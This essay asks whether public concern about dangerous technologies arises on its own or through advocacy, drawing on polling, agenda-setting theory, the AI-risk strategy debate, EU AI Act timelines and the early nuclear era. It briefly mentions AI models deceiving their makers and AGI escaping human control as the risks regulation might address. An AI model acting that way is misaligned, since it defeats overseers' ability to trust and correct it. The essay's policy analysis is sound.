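# Does public concern about a transformative technology arise on its own, or does advocacy bring it about?

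## What it means for a risk to become a public concern

Many technologies that changed how people live also brought dangers, and often the public came to worry about them and governments passed rules. This happened with nuclear weapons, leaded petrol, the refrigerant gases called CFCs and genetically modified crops, though at very different speeds. People who study such histories, and people who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) today, disagree about what starts this process. Some expect the public to notice a danger as it draws near. Others think the public will notice too late, or focus on the wrong danger, unless someone works to raise concern.

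Whether public attention comes by itself affects what people who fear a technology should do. If it does, they do better to study safeguards or draft laws than to campaign, so that sensible proposals are ready when politicians ask for them. Otherwise, waiting gives the industry time to grow, and rules for it become harder to write.

Someone who waits for public concern to arise on its own is relying on the default response, meaning the attention and regulation that a risk would get without a special campaign. The default response includes the ordinary work of scientists, reporters and inspectors. Advocacy is deliberate effort to change attention or policy. It can be elite advocacy, which addresses officials and experts, or public advocacy, which addresses everyone else. Public advocacy can take the form of an information campaign of books, films or advertising, or a popular movement that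 protests, lobbies and votes. An industry may respond with a counter-campaign to lower concern or block regulation. The line between the default response and advocacy is sometimes blurry. A chemist who publishes a finding is doing her job, but she has become an advocate by the time she has spent a month on television asking for a ban.

### Awareness, concern and salience

"Public concern" commonly covers three things. Awareness means having heard of a technology or of a risk it carries. Concern means saying, when asked, that a risk is serious or worrying. Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, as when they name it unprompted or base their vote on it. A hypothetical poll illustrates how much the three can differ. Suppose some home batteries give off a toxic gas, and a pollster calls 1,000 adults and asks four questions in this order.

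| Question | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| What is the country's most important problem? (no list of answers) | Salience | 4 people in 1,000 name battery gas |
| Have you heard anything about gas from home batteries? | Awareness | 45 per cent have |
| Some home batteries give off a toxic gas. How serious is this? | Concern | 66 per cent answer "very" or "somewhat" serious |
| Which of these ten dangers should the government tackle first? | Salience | Battery gas comes eighth |

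A campaigner could truthfully say that two thirds of the public are worried, and a minister could cite the same poll to reply that hardly anybody cares. Concern is higher than awareness because the third question explains the danger before asking about it. At least 21 in every 100 respondents expressed concern about something they had first heard of during the call. Their answers give some indication of how people react once they are told about the danger, but they are not evidence that these respondents were already worried.

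The standard American measure of salience is an open question that the polling company Gallup (2026) puts to about a thousand adults every month: "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" In July 2026, 28 per cent named the government or poor leadership, 12 per cent immigration and 11 per cent the cost of living. One per cent named the environment, pollution or climate change. "Advancement of computers/technology", the category that best fits a worry about AI, did not reach 1 per cent. Any single issue tends to score low on this question, even though respondents may give more than one answer (the July column adds up to 133 per cent). Some worry about AI may also be counted elsewhere, since somebody who fears that AI will take his job may answer "jobs", which belongs under unemployment.

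Salience can also change within weeks. Gallup's figure for immigration rose from 10 per cent in January 2026 to 20 per cent in February, then fell to 8 per cent in May. Its figure for war in the Middle East rose from under 1 per cent in February to 8 per cent in April, then fell to 3 per cent by July.

Poll results depend heavily on how a question is worded. The survey researchers Howard Schuman and Jacqueline Scott showed this in 1987 with a question about the country's most important problem. When interviewers asked it without suggesting answers, almost nobody named pollution, energy shortages, abortion or the quality of schools. When interviewers read those four out as a list, a majority picked one of them, although respondents were free to name something else. A ranking of concerns therefore depends on what the pollster lists, and a prompted question about a "danger" will tend to elicit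 more worry than one that also mentions benefits. Trends are reliable only where the wording stayed the same.

The environment is the standard example of concern without salience, where people want a danger dealt with but rarely think about it. When Congress was considering a bill to renew Superfund, the programme for cleaning up toxic waste sites, Resources' *Public Opinion on the Environment* described large majorities of Americans in every class and social group as deeply committed to a safe environment. Most of them had no idea of the bill's pros and cons and were content to leave the means to their representatives. In Gallup's seven surveys from January to July 2026, no more than 1 per cent of respondents ever named the environment as the top problem. The two sources are far apart in time and measure different things, but the combination of concern and low salience is fairly common.

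Where polls are missing, researchers count news stories. Nisbet (2006), for instance, used twenty-five years of coverage. Such counts provide a long series with little effort, but they measure what editors printed, which readers may have skipped. A researcher who uses coverage to measure public attention also cannot cite coverage as the cause of that attention, because the argument would be circular.

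### Why severity is not enough

In 1971 the sociologist Herbert Blumer argued that a harmful condition becomes a social problem through a process of collective definition. He observed that societies live with dire conditions for decades without treating them as problems, then take alarm when the conditions have not changed or have even improved. Racial injustice in the United States was far worse in the 1920s and 1930s than when he wrote, yet sociologists showed little interest in it until the Supreme Court's decision on school desegregation and the riot in Watts, Los Angeles. Blumer divided the process into five stages, which most candidate problems do not complete. People recognise a condition as a problem; the press, the churches, the legislature and other respectable bodies accept it as a legitimate subject; rival interests fight over it; officials negotiate a plan; and those who carry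 out the plan alter it in practice.

Blumer went further and held that a problem does not exist for a society until the society recognises it. Taken literally, this would mean that recognition can never come late, and there would be nothing to debate. The weaker claim, that severity alone does not produce concern, is more useful. It is a reason not to wait for harm to create concern by itself. But it does not single out campaigners as the cause of concern, because Blumer's list of things that might bring recognition includes agitation, violence, politicians, the mass media, groups with something to gain, and accident.

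People become concerned about some issues with less prompting than others. They meet obtrusive issues, such as prices, in their own lives, but learn of unobtrusive ones only through others' reports. Zucker (1978), in *The Variable Nature of News Media Influence*, proposed that the news media influence opinion more when an issue is less obtrusive and has been prominent for less time, and presented data on American network television that fitted the pattern. Later research mostly supports this. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004) described the evidence from scores of studies as mixed but, on the whole, supporting a link, often causal, between what the media cover and what the public thinks important, especially for unobtrusive issues like foreign policy. According to *Agenda Setting Theory*, people rely on journalists' cues most when a subject seems important to them and they feel they lack information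 about it.

If Zucker is right, waiting for public concern is a reasonable plan when people can see or feel the danger. But most dangers of a new technology are unobtrusive until they do damage, so waiting for the public means waiting for reporters and whoever tips them off. One technology can also carry both an obtrusive harm and an unobtrusive one, such as lost jobs and a small chance of catastrophe. Without advocacy, the public would probably focus on the jobs.

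### Competition for attention

Dangers also compete for attention with each other and with everything else in the news. Hilgartner and Bosk (1988), in *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems*, treat public attention as a scarce resource. Claims about problems compete in "public arenas" such as newspapers, courts, films and congressional committees. Each arena has a limited carrying capacity, such as the number of columns in a newspaper or hearings a committee can hold. As Geels and Penna (2015) summarise the outcome, a few problems reach celebrity status, a larger number get some attention because professionals and activists keep them alive, and most stay on the margins.

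Maratea's *The e-Rise and Fall of Social Problems* lists five factors that Hilgartner and Bosk thought decide which claims win public attention. A claim does better if it is dramatic, stays novel without saturating its audience, has political and economic interests behind it, suits the working habits of the arena, and touches on wider cultural preoccupations. The severity of the problem is not one of the five. Maratea studied blogs and found that the internet adds almost unlimited space for claims but gives people no more time to attend to them. Readers and journalists concentrated on a small number of well-known blogs.

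A risk that nobody promotes will probably lose public attention to one that somebody does, which is a reason not to wait. But early campaigners may use up the novelty of their subject and bore people well before the danger is close. Elite advocacy avoids part of this problem because, as Maratea notes, insiders with established ties to policymakers can press their claims in forums that the public never sees.

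### The rise and fall of an issue

The best-known account of how public attention changes over time is the "issue-attention cycle", which Downs (1972) described in *Up and Down with Ecology* during a surge of American interest in the environment. The first Earth Day had taken place not long before (Gupta and Jenkins-Smith, 2015), and attitudes had changed much faster than the environment had.

Downs distinguished five stages of public attention to a problem. In the pre-problem stage, a bad condition exists and some experts or interest groups are already alarmed, but the public pays little attention. In the second stage, a dramatic series of events, or something else, makes the public aware of the problem and alarmed by it, and people become euphorically confident that society can fix it quickly. In the third, they gradually realise what a solution would cost and that a great many of them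 benefit from the arrangements behind the problem. Interest declines in the fourth stage because some people get discouraged, others feel threatened and others get bored, and by then a newer issue is usually attracting attention. In the post-problem stage, the issue receives less attention for a long time, with occasional revivals of interest. However, the agencies and programmes founded during the burst of interest almost always survive, and the issue gets more attention on average than it did in the pre-problem stage.

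Downs based all this on his impression of one issue. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tried to test his account by coding 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 on which the US federal government founded, replaced or abolished an organisation. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. The environment had no events before the 1960s, and two thirds of its total fell in the 1970s and early 1980s. Activity peaked at the same time as public concern or just after it. In the five areas where the dates allowed a comparison, activity was on average 66 per cent higher after the peak decade than before, which fits Downs's claim that the institutions persist. The measure is rough, because an agency can change its name without anybody caring, and some of that 66 per cent may reflect only the general growth of the federal government. Finding a cycle also doesn't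 explain what causes it, and Nisbet complained that researchers had repeatedly observed such waves but had done little to specify or test what drives them.

On Downs's account, then, those who wait for the public to take an interest may well see it happen, but the interest will be brief and may come late. He thought that conditions are usually far worse in the pre-problem stage than by the time the public takes an interest, so a delay meant years of needless suffering from, say, poverty or malnutrition. With a technology still under development, the danger would instead grow while only the experts were alarmed, and public interest might not surge until the technology was already widespread.

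### From attention to policy

Public attention alone does not produce laws. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon described three largely separate streams: problems that officials notice, proposals that specialists work on, and politics, meaning elections and the national mood. Occasionally a crisis or a change of government brings the three together and opens a policy window, a short period in which a new policy becomes possible. Officials then turn to proposals that already exist, which is why Kingdon gave so much weight to people who spend years preparing an idea and getting specialists used to it. His account supports waiting for the public to become concerned, as long as people develop proposals in the meantime.

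Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents as focusing events, which are sudden, visible events that draw wide attention to a danger. Their political effects depended heavily on whether an organised community of experts or campaigners was ready to interpret the event and press for a response. Hurricanes had little such community behind them and led to less change than their damage would suggest. The opportunity is also brief, since audiences become less receptive once the alarm over an event eases, a point that Maratea takes from the sociologist Sheldon Ungar. If this is right, a strategy of waiting for an accident depends on other people having organised before it happens.

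### What would have happened otherwise

These ideas are hard to test on real cases because nobody can watch the same danger unfold twice, once with advocates and once without. In the battery gas example, suppose a family dies, a newspaper runs a series about it, and concern doubles within the year. The deaths would look like the cause, even if a campaign group founded three years earlier had given the reporter her data and the names of four other victims. Without the group, the coroner might have recorded one more household accident. Without the deaths, the group might have gone on writing letters that nobody answered. If both were necessary, the whole increase depended on each of them, and the question of what share the campaign caused has no answer.

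The causes of public concern also affect one another. Writing about election campaigns, the Social Science Research Council (SSRC) observes that candidates and media elites try to exploit events and even create them. Advocates can do the same with a protest march or a well-timed report. Concern can also strengthen advocacy. Campaign groups attract members and money when concern is already rising, so a large movement may be a result of the concern it seems to have caused. Checking which rose first helps a little in separating cause from effect. So does looking at cases in which a campaign ran for years without an accident, an accident happened without a campaign, or two countries encountered the same technology but had different advocates.

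A separate worry is that historians and sociologists mostly write about dangers that became famous. A danger that never troubled anybody leaves few polls, headlines or memoirs, and researchers rarely study it, so counting the well-known cases cannot show how often the default response fails. Blumer complained in 1971 that his colleagues had hardly any studies of how some harmful conditions win recognition while others never do. Successes of the default response are also missing, because there is no struggle to write about when an engineer finds a fault and a regulator has it fixed in a month. The famous cases may therefore make advocacy look more necessary than it is, and they leave out dangers that needed advocates but had none. Nobody knows how many of these quiet successes and neglected dangers there are.

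## The arguments for waiting and for campaigning early

Since 2013, people who fear advanced AI have argued about how much of the response they can leave to everybody else. Their main worry is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most intellectual work at least as well as people and that people might fail to control. Those who advise waiting do so for different reasons. Some expect society to respond by default. Some expect to know more later and would rather spend their effort then. Others think campaigns do damage even when the danger is real. Somebody can hold any one of these views without the other two, and evidence against one often doesn't count against the others.

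### The expectation that society will respond

In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that tries to prevent AGI from destroying humanity. He asked whether the world's elites would handle AGI well without special efforts by people like his colleagues, and sketched an argument that they would. He took its basic structure from Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk. The argument has three premises: visible signs will probably precede AGI; if they do, leaders will probably take safety measures; and if leaders take safety measures, things will turn out fine.

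Muehlhauser gave reasons for each step. Governments had dealt effectively with the risk from asteroids and were spending heavily on climate change, and leaders have a more selfish reason to prevent an AI disaster than to prevent warming. Signs of advanced AI might be visible beforehand because performance in vision, speech and games had mostly improved smoothly, and new ideas often take years of tweaking before they work. Leaders could also find good advisers by crude methods, such as checking who has won a Nobel prize, and early AI systems might help make later ones safe.

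He did not endorse any of this. He wrote that elites often fail to act despite plenty of warning, and he put the chance that AGI would arrive without visible signs at more than 10 per cent. He also expected the safety measures to fall short. In a follow-up, *Elites and AI*, Muehlhauser (2013) gave his own answer as "probably not" and collected other people's opinions, which he warned were not a representative sample. The researcher Paul Christiano expected serious observers to see AGI coming well in advance, perhaps by years, and thought that each problem of control would follow a slightly easier one with slightly lower stakes. The cryptographer Wei Dai also imagined steady progress, but expected elites to scramble at the last minute to slow AI down, probably too late to matter.

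Stefan Schubert, a philosopher, gave a more general reason for hope in 2016. He argued that people who predict disasters tend to underestimate how hard others will work to avoid them, and called this "sleepwalk bias". Marx, for example, expected the ruling classes to do nothing that would avert a revolution. People who forecast chaos from the millennium bug, which threatened to make computers misread the year 2000, failed to account for the people who would fix it. Schubert suggested that the bias arises because extending a trend is easier than working out how people will react to it, and because forecasters mix predictions of what will happen with warnings about what will happen if nobody acts.

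Schubert claimed only that this was one consideration among several, and that disasters happen less often than people expect. Critics pointed to disasters that people foresaw but did not prevent, such as the Second World War and the collapse of major fisheries. Neither list is strong evidence, because neither is a fair sample of past warnings.

Schubert's examples also raise a problem for the case for staying quiet. Programmers fixed the millennium bug because other people had warned them about it. Schubert himself noted that a gloomy forecast can prove false because it prompts people to act, and that a cheerful one might defeat itself in the same way. Warnings are therefore part of how a default response comes about. If everyone who understands a danger keeps silent because they are sure society will respond, society will have fewer warnings to respond to. Some warnings would come without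 a campaign, but it is unclear whether they would be enough.

Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at the forecasting institute Epoch AI, made the most detailed case for the default response. In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023), he complained that stories about AI catastrophe take an "inattentive humanity" for granted. In one such story, a virus made with the help of AI kills about a thousand people, and the public forgets it as quickly as an oil spill. Schubert had objected that people don't expect a series of bigger spills after an oil spill, but they would expect bigger accidents after one involving a poorly understood technology that gets more powerful every year. Barnett agreed, and gave three premises for expecting serious regulation.

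- People think ahead, and they frequently take the advice of well-informed experts.
- AI will become more capable gradually and noticeably over years, so people will have time to study how weaker systems fail.
- Safety, including not being killed by AI, is a natural thing for people to care about.

He estimated a 60 to 90 per cent chance that before 2035 the United States would adopt rules that include sensible tests for whether the most powerful models are deceiving their makers. He also pointed to the burst of political interest in AI during 2023, which he attributed mainly to impressive new language models rather than to campaigners. Others immediately disputed this explanation.

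### What people do when they see smoke

The best-known attack on the first two premises is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), which predates Barnett's essay. Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argued that people would not take visible signs as a reason to act. He started from a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Students who sat alone reported the smoke 75 per cent of the time. Of those who sat with two actors who pretended not to care, only 10 per cent did. In five of eight groups of three ordinary students, nobody reported it, even when the smoke made them cough.

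Yudkowsky attributed this to embarrassment. Nobody wants to look frightened, so everyone stays calm while glancing at the others, who are doing the same. When a fire alarm sounds, each person knows that everyone else has heard it too, so leaving is no longer embarrassing. He thought no event would serve as a fire alarm for AGI. He expected experts to keep finding their work difficult and to keep telling the public that AGI was far away, whether or not it was.

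He argued that outsiders had little chance of predicting when a technology would arrive if its inventors could be badly wrong, and some historical cases supported him. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he ran one. These striking cases were chosen because they fit the argument, and plenty of other technologies took as long as people predicted. But they do show that experts can keep thinking a technology is far off until shortly before it arrives.

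Katja Grace (2021), of the research group AI Impacts, replied that societies rarely escape danger by waiting for an alarm. She noted that people often ignore real fire alarms, and that in a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people with calm companions stayed seated while an alarm rang. She accepted that fear of embarrassment makes people less cautious than they should be. But concern can still build gradually as evidence accumulates and a few people speak before it is respectable to do so. She thought that worry about climate change, the ozone layer and recombinant DNA had grown this way, from ambiguous evidence and without a single moment that convinced everyone, though she knew some of these histories only slightly.

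Grace's account seems closer to how most public worries develop, and it suggests that people are unlikely to stay paralysed until the last moment. But it offers less support for waiting, because the process she described depends on people who take the risk of speaking early. She suggested that Stephen Hawking's statement that AI was a problem worked more like a fire alarm than AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion at the board game Go, did. A famous physicist who makes such a statement takes responsibility for the judgement, whereas a technical advance worries some people and not others.

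Barnett's second premise has held up fairly well. In 2011 Yudkowsky pictured AGI emerging from a small team in a basement, with little visible effect on the world beforehand. AI has instead come from large companies that sell it to the public and announce each improvement. But people can watch systems become more capable for years and still reach opposite conclusions about whether they are dangerous.

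### Attention to the wrong risk

Barnett's third premise, that people naturally care about safety, doesn't specify which danger they will care about. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, mainly as a critic of campaigners, predicted in *Seductive Salience* in 2026 that voters would soon know that AI matters without knowing how. He expected people to blame AI for unemployment and cultural grievances whatever the real causes were. The dangers he considered most pressing, including cyberattacks, biological misuse and unpredictable behaviour by advanced models, might give little visible warning. He also noticed that many of AI's critics think it is a scam, which makes them poor allies for anyone who thinks it is too powerful.

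A government could respond to public concern by taxing AI firms to retrain workers, and still do nothing about loss of control. Barnett's prediction of "regulation" could therefore come true even if the regulation did not address the danger he had in mind. He partly granted this. He worried that legislators would act hastily and with a poor understanding, as he thought the US Congress had in 1998, when it banned people from bypassing the digital locks on copyrighted works, even where the copying itself was legal. Some critics think the ban discouraged research on cryptography and so made computer systems less secure. Barnett also doubted that the default response would cover every problem. He thought it might miss the slow, long-term drift of AI systems' values.

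Barnett later moved further from the campaigners. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett, who has since co-founded an AI company, wrote that societies usually regulate technologies too heavily and that he could hardly name one that was clearly under-regulated. If he is right, more advocacy would probably make AI rules too strict. This is a much stronger claim than his earlier one, and he said he was listing his views without justifying them at length. One reader offered synthetic biology and gain-of-function research, which includes experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, as counterexamples. Showing that a technology is over-regulated requires comparing the losses its rules cause with the harm they prevent, and Barnett did not do this for any technology.

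### MIRI's search for historical parallels

Whether policymakers usually cope with such dangers is partly a historical question. MIRI asked Jonah Sinick, a former researcher at the charity evaluator GiveWell, to look into it, and committed in advance to publishing their correspondence. MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (2013) presents the initial findings.

Sinick and Muehlhauser first chose six features that would make a past case informative about AGI. In such a case, the threat arrives at a somewhat unpredictable time, and the world has little experience of it. A good outcome requires difficult global coordination and a lot of careful work in advance. Policymakers have strong personal reasons to solve the problem, and the stakes are global. Most cases had only some of these features.

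| Case | What MIRI concluded |
|---|---|
| Climate change | A poor guide, because the expected damage is much smaller and falls mostly on poor people rather than on policymakers |
| Financial crisis of 2008 | Similar enough to give "some small reason" for concern |
| Geomagnetic storms | Too small a risk to compare |
| Eradication of smallpox | Only somewhat similar, since the disease had been around for millennia |
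| CFCs | Possibly a surprisingly swift success, but it needed more study |
| Cuban missile crisis | Many poor decisions, but Sinick's verdict was only a guess |
| Cyberwarfare | No verdict, because experts disagreed too much |

The financial crisis counted against optimism because it hurt a very broad range of people, many of them powerful, who still failed to foresee and prevent it. Senior officials had dismissed a regulator's warnings about excessive borrowing, and no agency was responsible for some of the risks. Sinick was one of the optimists in Muehlhauser's collection of opinions, but he called the episode a "small but significant challenge" to the view that policymakers will deal with AI successfully. He had read only one book on the crisis, by a former vice-chairman of the Federal Reserve, and for CFCs he had summarised only the first hundred pages of another book.

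MIRI said that it could not draw confident conclusions. The study was also about how well policymakers coped, not what first made them pay attention.

### The value of waiting to know more

A person who expects no help from the public might still prefer to wait. In *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*, the economist Robin Hanson (2017) asked why society should not mostly deal with problems of AI control when they arise. He compared AI systems to firms and governments, which are already more powerful and in a sense smarter than individuals. Their owners and managers have good reasons to keep control of them, and law, competition, social norms and politics mostly handle the remaining problems. He thought that effort spent now would teach people little about controlling future AI systems, because they know so little about how those systems will work.

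Hanson allowed one important exception, which he and Yudkowsky call "foom", in which one small team's AI improves itself so quickly that within hours or months it is more powerful than the rest of the world combined. Nobody would have time to learn from weaker versions, so the first one would have to be safe from the start. Hanson thought this unlikely. Two years later, in *Conversation with Robin Hanson on AI risk and forecasting*, he added that money spent now is not available later, and that he expected to see concrete signs of trouble before it was too late.

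Hanson's argument therefore depends on early systems being weak enough to learn from, and on people recognising the signs. In reply, a contributor to *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk* accepted his reasoning about present and future resources but thought the signs that justify starting work might already have passed. The contributor added that Christiano doubted foom and still considered the work urgent. The dispute is hard to settle unless those who want to wait say in advance which sign would make them start work. Yudkowsky pressed them on this with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If astronomers knew that aliens would land in thirty years, anyone who proposed to do nothing yet would need a schedule showing what should start when, or they would just be procrastinating.

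The philosopher Toby Ord, writing for the Global Priorities Project in 2014, agreed with part of Hanson's case. The further off a danger is, the less anyone knows about its form or how best to prevent it, a problem Ord called nearsightedness. Someone might spend ten years making a certain kind of AI safe and then find that this kind never mattered, or that ordinary researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same work done later. He had a long wait in mind, because experts in a recent survey had given a median date of 2040 for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI.

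But Ord thought some work should start early. Changing the direction of a large effort, acquiring skills and gaining political influence are all worth more the sooner they happen. Some research has to be done in a fixed order, so it also needs an early start. Most importantly, early work can increase the amount of work that others do later. He suggested that an hour spent recruiting people might produce a hundred hours of later work. Nearsightedness is also less of a problem when building up money, influence and supporters, because people can redirect them once they understand the danger better.

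The argument from better information favours delaying detailed research but, on Ord's account, starting early to build support. He had in mind people who would give part of their working lives or money to the cause, not a mass movement of voters. He also warned that recruiting too fast could change a movement's values or make it collapse. His reasoning extends to public campaigns only if a large body of supporters can be redirected as easily as savings.

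### The damage a campaign can do

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), Leicht argued against the efforts then under way to create a popular movement about AI risk. His first premise was that useful policies on AI change quickly as the technology does. A movement formed around stopping at the level of GPT-4, a model released in 2023, or around a fixed threshold for the computing power used in training, would have been making unworkable demands by 2025. Experts can quickly drop an outdated proposal, but people who have marched for it tend to see a change as betrayal.

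Other movements can measure their progress. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone agreed that fewer deaths meant success. Nobody can see the risk of human extinction fall from one year to the next. Leicht expected a movement without such a measure to drift towards more popular causes, including jobs, inequality, the environment and dislike of big technology firms, which would then determine its demands.

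Leicht also thought a movement could damage support that already existed. Politicians treat letters and calls from voters as a sign of a wider mood, but pay less attention if they suspect astroturfing, the practice of passing off an organised, funded effort as spontaneous. Opponents could then dismiss sincere concern as bought. The experts would suffer too, because most people know little about AI safety and would judge the whole field by its most embarrassing protest. Leicht acknowledged research showing that radical groups can help moderate ones if the public sees the two as clearly separate. He doubted the public would see them that way, because the groups would probably share funders.

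Leicht supported these predictions mostly with comparisons to other political movements. They also depend partly on how the public responds by default. Leicht thought that broad public support for regulating AI already existed and that a lack of it was unlikely to be holding policy back. If so, a movement has little to gain and something to lose. The case for a movement is stronger if support is shallow, or if politicians ignore it until somebody organises it. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argued instead for a broad coalition that would turn people's anxiety and anger about AI into political action. On that view, a movement would attract large numbers of people through the same wider grievances that Leicht feared would take it over.

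In *Seductive Salience*, Leicht extended the argument from movements to public attention in general. Once an issue becomes highly salient, he wrote, its politics depend more on the economy and the national mood than on the merits of a policy. Attention is effective for blocking a bill, because people who agree on nothing else can all oppose it. It can also help pass a large, simple measure, such as redistribution, that would never pass without public attention. It works poorly for rules whose small details determine whether they help or do harm, and he put most safety regulation for advanced AI in this group. The argument is persuasive if the goal is a precise rule, but less so if the goal is to stop development, and Leicht granted that people who think disaster very likely would accept imprecise progress.

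In 2023, when prominent scientists were warning the public that AI could cause human extinction, some people in the campaigners' own circle feared a different harm. If AGI was still more than ten years away, they argued, by 2028 the public would have seen useful products and some ordinary harms but no catastrophe, and the warnings would look silly. Politicians who had staked their reputations on them would be reluctant to do so again, just as the risk became serious. Others doubted this because AI would keep improving in the meantime, and they thought few people would call the warnings a false alarm while watching AI transform their work. Those who were worried answered that people who enjoy a technology every day, and have seen no disaster, will come to think it harmless. They wanted campaigners to say more clearly that nobody knew when AGI would arrive, but they did not conclude that everyone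 should have kept quiet.

Barnett and Leicht both supported some advocacy, most of it elite advocacy. In 2023 Barnett backed people trying to make AI policy well targeted and based on good evidence, and said he was arguing mainly against public advocacy. Leicht wants specialists to draft policies, test how they sound and circulate them among politicians before the issue becomes salient. He also favours narrow organisations that speak for a particular group, such as young people or artists. He conceded that if companies spend heavily to prevent any regulation, campaigners who respond by stirring up the public are acting rationally, and he admitted being troubled that his plan delays the public's say in the matter.

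### How early is early enough

Wei Dai's last-minute scramble shows why concern must arrive early enough to leave time for making laws before the danger. Suppose that, without a campaign, concern becomes strong enough to start lawmaking *g* months before the danger arrives, and that binding policy takes *L* months from then. Waiting suffices only if *g* is at least *L*. A campaign that brings concern forward by *c* months increases the available time to *g + c* months. It changes the outcome only if *g* is less than *L* and *g + c* is at least *L*.

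The European Union's AI Act gives a realistic value for *L*. The European Commission proposed it on 21 April 2021. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, after 39 months, and the first bans applied six months later. The duties most relevant to the dangers in this debate are those on companies that provide general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT. They applied from 2 August 2025, 51 months after the proposal. Using 51 months favors the argument for waiting, because it leaves out the time between the Commission's white paper in February 2020 and the proposal, as well as the further year before the Commission could fine providers, in August 2026.

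The process can be shorter when a bill is already under way. Negotiators wrote most of the duties on general-purpose models into the Act after ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022. Counted from that date, *L* was only 32 months. The table shows how many months before or after the danger the law would apply, for several values of *g* and a hypothetical campaign that advances concern by 18 months.

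| Months of concern without a campaign (*g*) | No campaign, no bill (*L* = 51) | Campaign only (*c* = 18) | Bill in progress only (*L* = 32) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 39 late | 21 late | 20 late | 2 late |
| 24 | 27 late | 9 late | 8 late | 10 early |
| 36 | 15 late | 3 early | 4 early | 22 early |
| 48 | 3 late | 15 early | 16 early | 34 early |
| 60 | 9 early | 27 early | 28 early | 46 early |

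With no bill in progress, the campaign makes the difference only when *g* is at least 33 months and less than 51. If *g* is shorter, the law comes too late even with the campaign, and if it is longer, the law comes in time without it. Cutting a month from *L* has the same effect as adding a month to *g*, so the quiet preparation that Leicht recommends can substitute for a campaign. If the public would give only two years' notice, the law comes in time only with both preparation and a campaign.

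Nobody deciding whether to campaign knows *g*. If every value from 0 to 72 months were equally likely, and no bill were in progress, waiting would succeed 29 per cent of the time. The campaign would get the law passed in time in another 25 per cent of cases, and in the remaining 46 per cent the law would arrive too late either way. The even spread is made up, and a different one would change the figures a good deal. Still, someone can believe both that waiting will probably fail and that a campaign will probably make no difference.

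The calculation treats *L* as fixed, but frightened governments can act very fast. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and with an *L* that short, waiting would succeed in every row of the table. But the same alarm helped lead the United States to invade Iraq eighteen months later, although Iraq had no part in the attacks and turned out not to have the weapons that the US government had warned of. A group of officials and policy advocates had wanted to remove Iraq's government for years, and the attacks made their case much easier to argue, which fits Kingdon's account of policy windows.

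A campaign can also increase *L*. If it makes AI a partisan issue and adds ten months to the legislative process, bringing concern forward by 18 months gains only eight. The formula also assumes that concern lasts once it arrives, but Downs expected it to fade. If interest lasts two years and a law takes four, interest stirred up by a campaign that begins too early could fade before the law passes.

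## Nuclear weapons, 1945–1985: concern that rose and fell apart from the arsenal

The American public could not worry about atomic bombs until 6 August 1945, because the government had kept the project that built them secret. Only people inside the project could raise an alarm. In June 1945 a committee of scientists at its Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, led by the physicist James Franck, did so in the *Report of the Committee on Political and Social Problems* (1945), which historians call the Franck Report. They warned that the United States could keep the bomb to itself for a few years at most, since scientists elsewhere knew the underlying physics, and that an arms race was certain without international control. According to Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, they opposed using the bomb on an occupied city and wanted a demonstration first.

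The warning reached officials but did not change their plans. The physicist Leo Szilard then circulated a petition, which 69 people signed in Chicago and 67 at the project's site in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. According to the Nuclear Museum, neither President Truman nor his Secretary of War saw it before the bombing of Hiroshima. Wartime secrecy rules prohibited going to the newspapers, so elite advocacy was the only kind available. The forecast proved accurate when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

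### What the scientists won and lost in 1946

Hiroshima made nearly everybody aware of the bomb at once, and no campaigner had to persuade people that it mattered. In 1945 the magazine editor Norman Cousins called national sovereignty "preposterous now" (Wilson Quarterly, *long march*, 1987). Reporters and politicians wanted somebody to explain the new weapon, and the scientists who had built it were the obvious people to ask. Franck's committee became the core of the group that founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in September 1945. Other scientists from the project went to Washington to lobby.

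They first opposed a bill, backed by the War Department, that would have given army officers a large say in atomic research and threatened scientists with long prison terms for breaches of secrecy. Congress instead passed the Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946 and which put a commission of five civilians in charge. This was a partial win, since the Act kept strict secrecy and the commission went on to build thousands of bombs.

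Many of the scientists cared more about international control, which they failed to get. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations, under which an international authority would own or manage every dangerous step in producing atomic energy. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to give up its bombs first, and refused to give up its own veto over punishments for cheating. By the end of the year the plan had effectively failed. The scientists could get civilian control by persuading Congress, but international control also needed Stalin's agreement, which concern among Americans could not secure.

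### Fallout

In the early 1950s most Americans still trusted the armed forces to protect them from an atomic attack. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986), a review of more than fifty surveys and experiments, cites a poll in which 68 per cent expected the military to protect them completely or at least prevent heavy damage. Fallout, the radioactive dust from bomb tests, was harder to ignore because it fell on people in peacetime.

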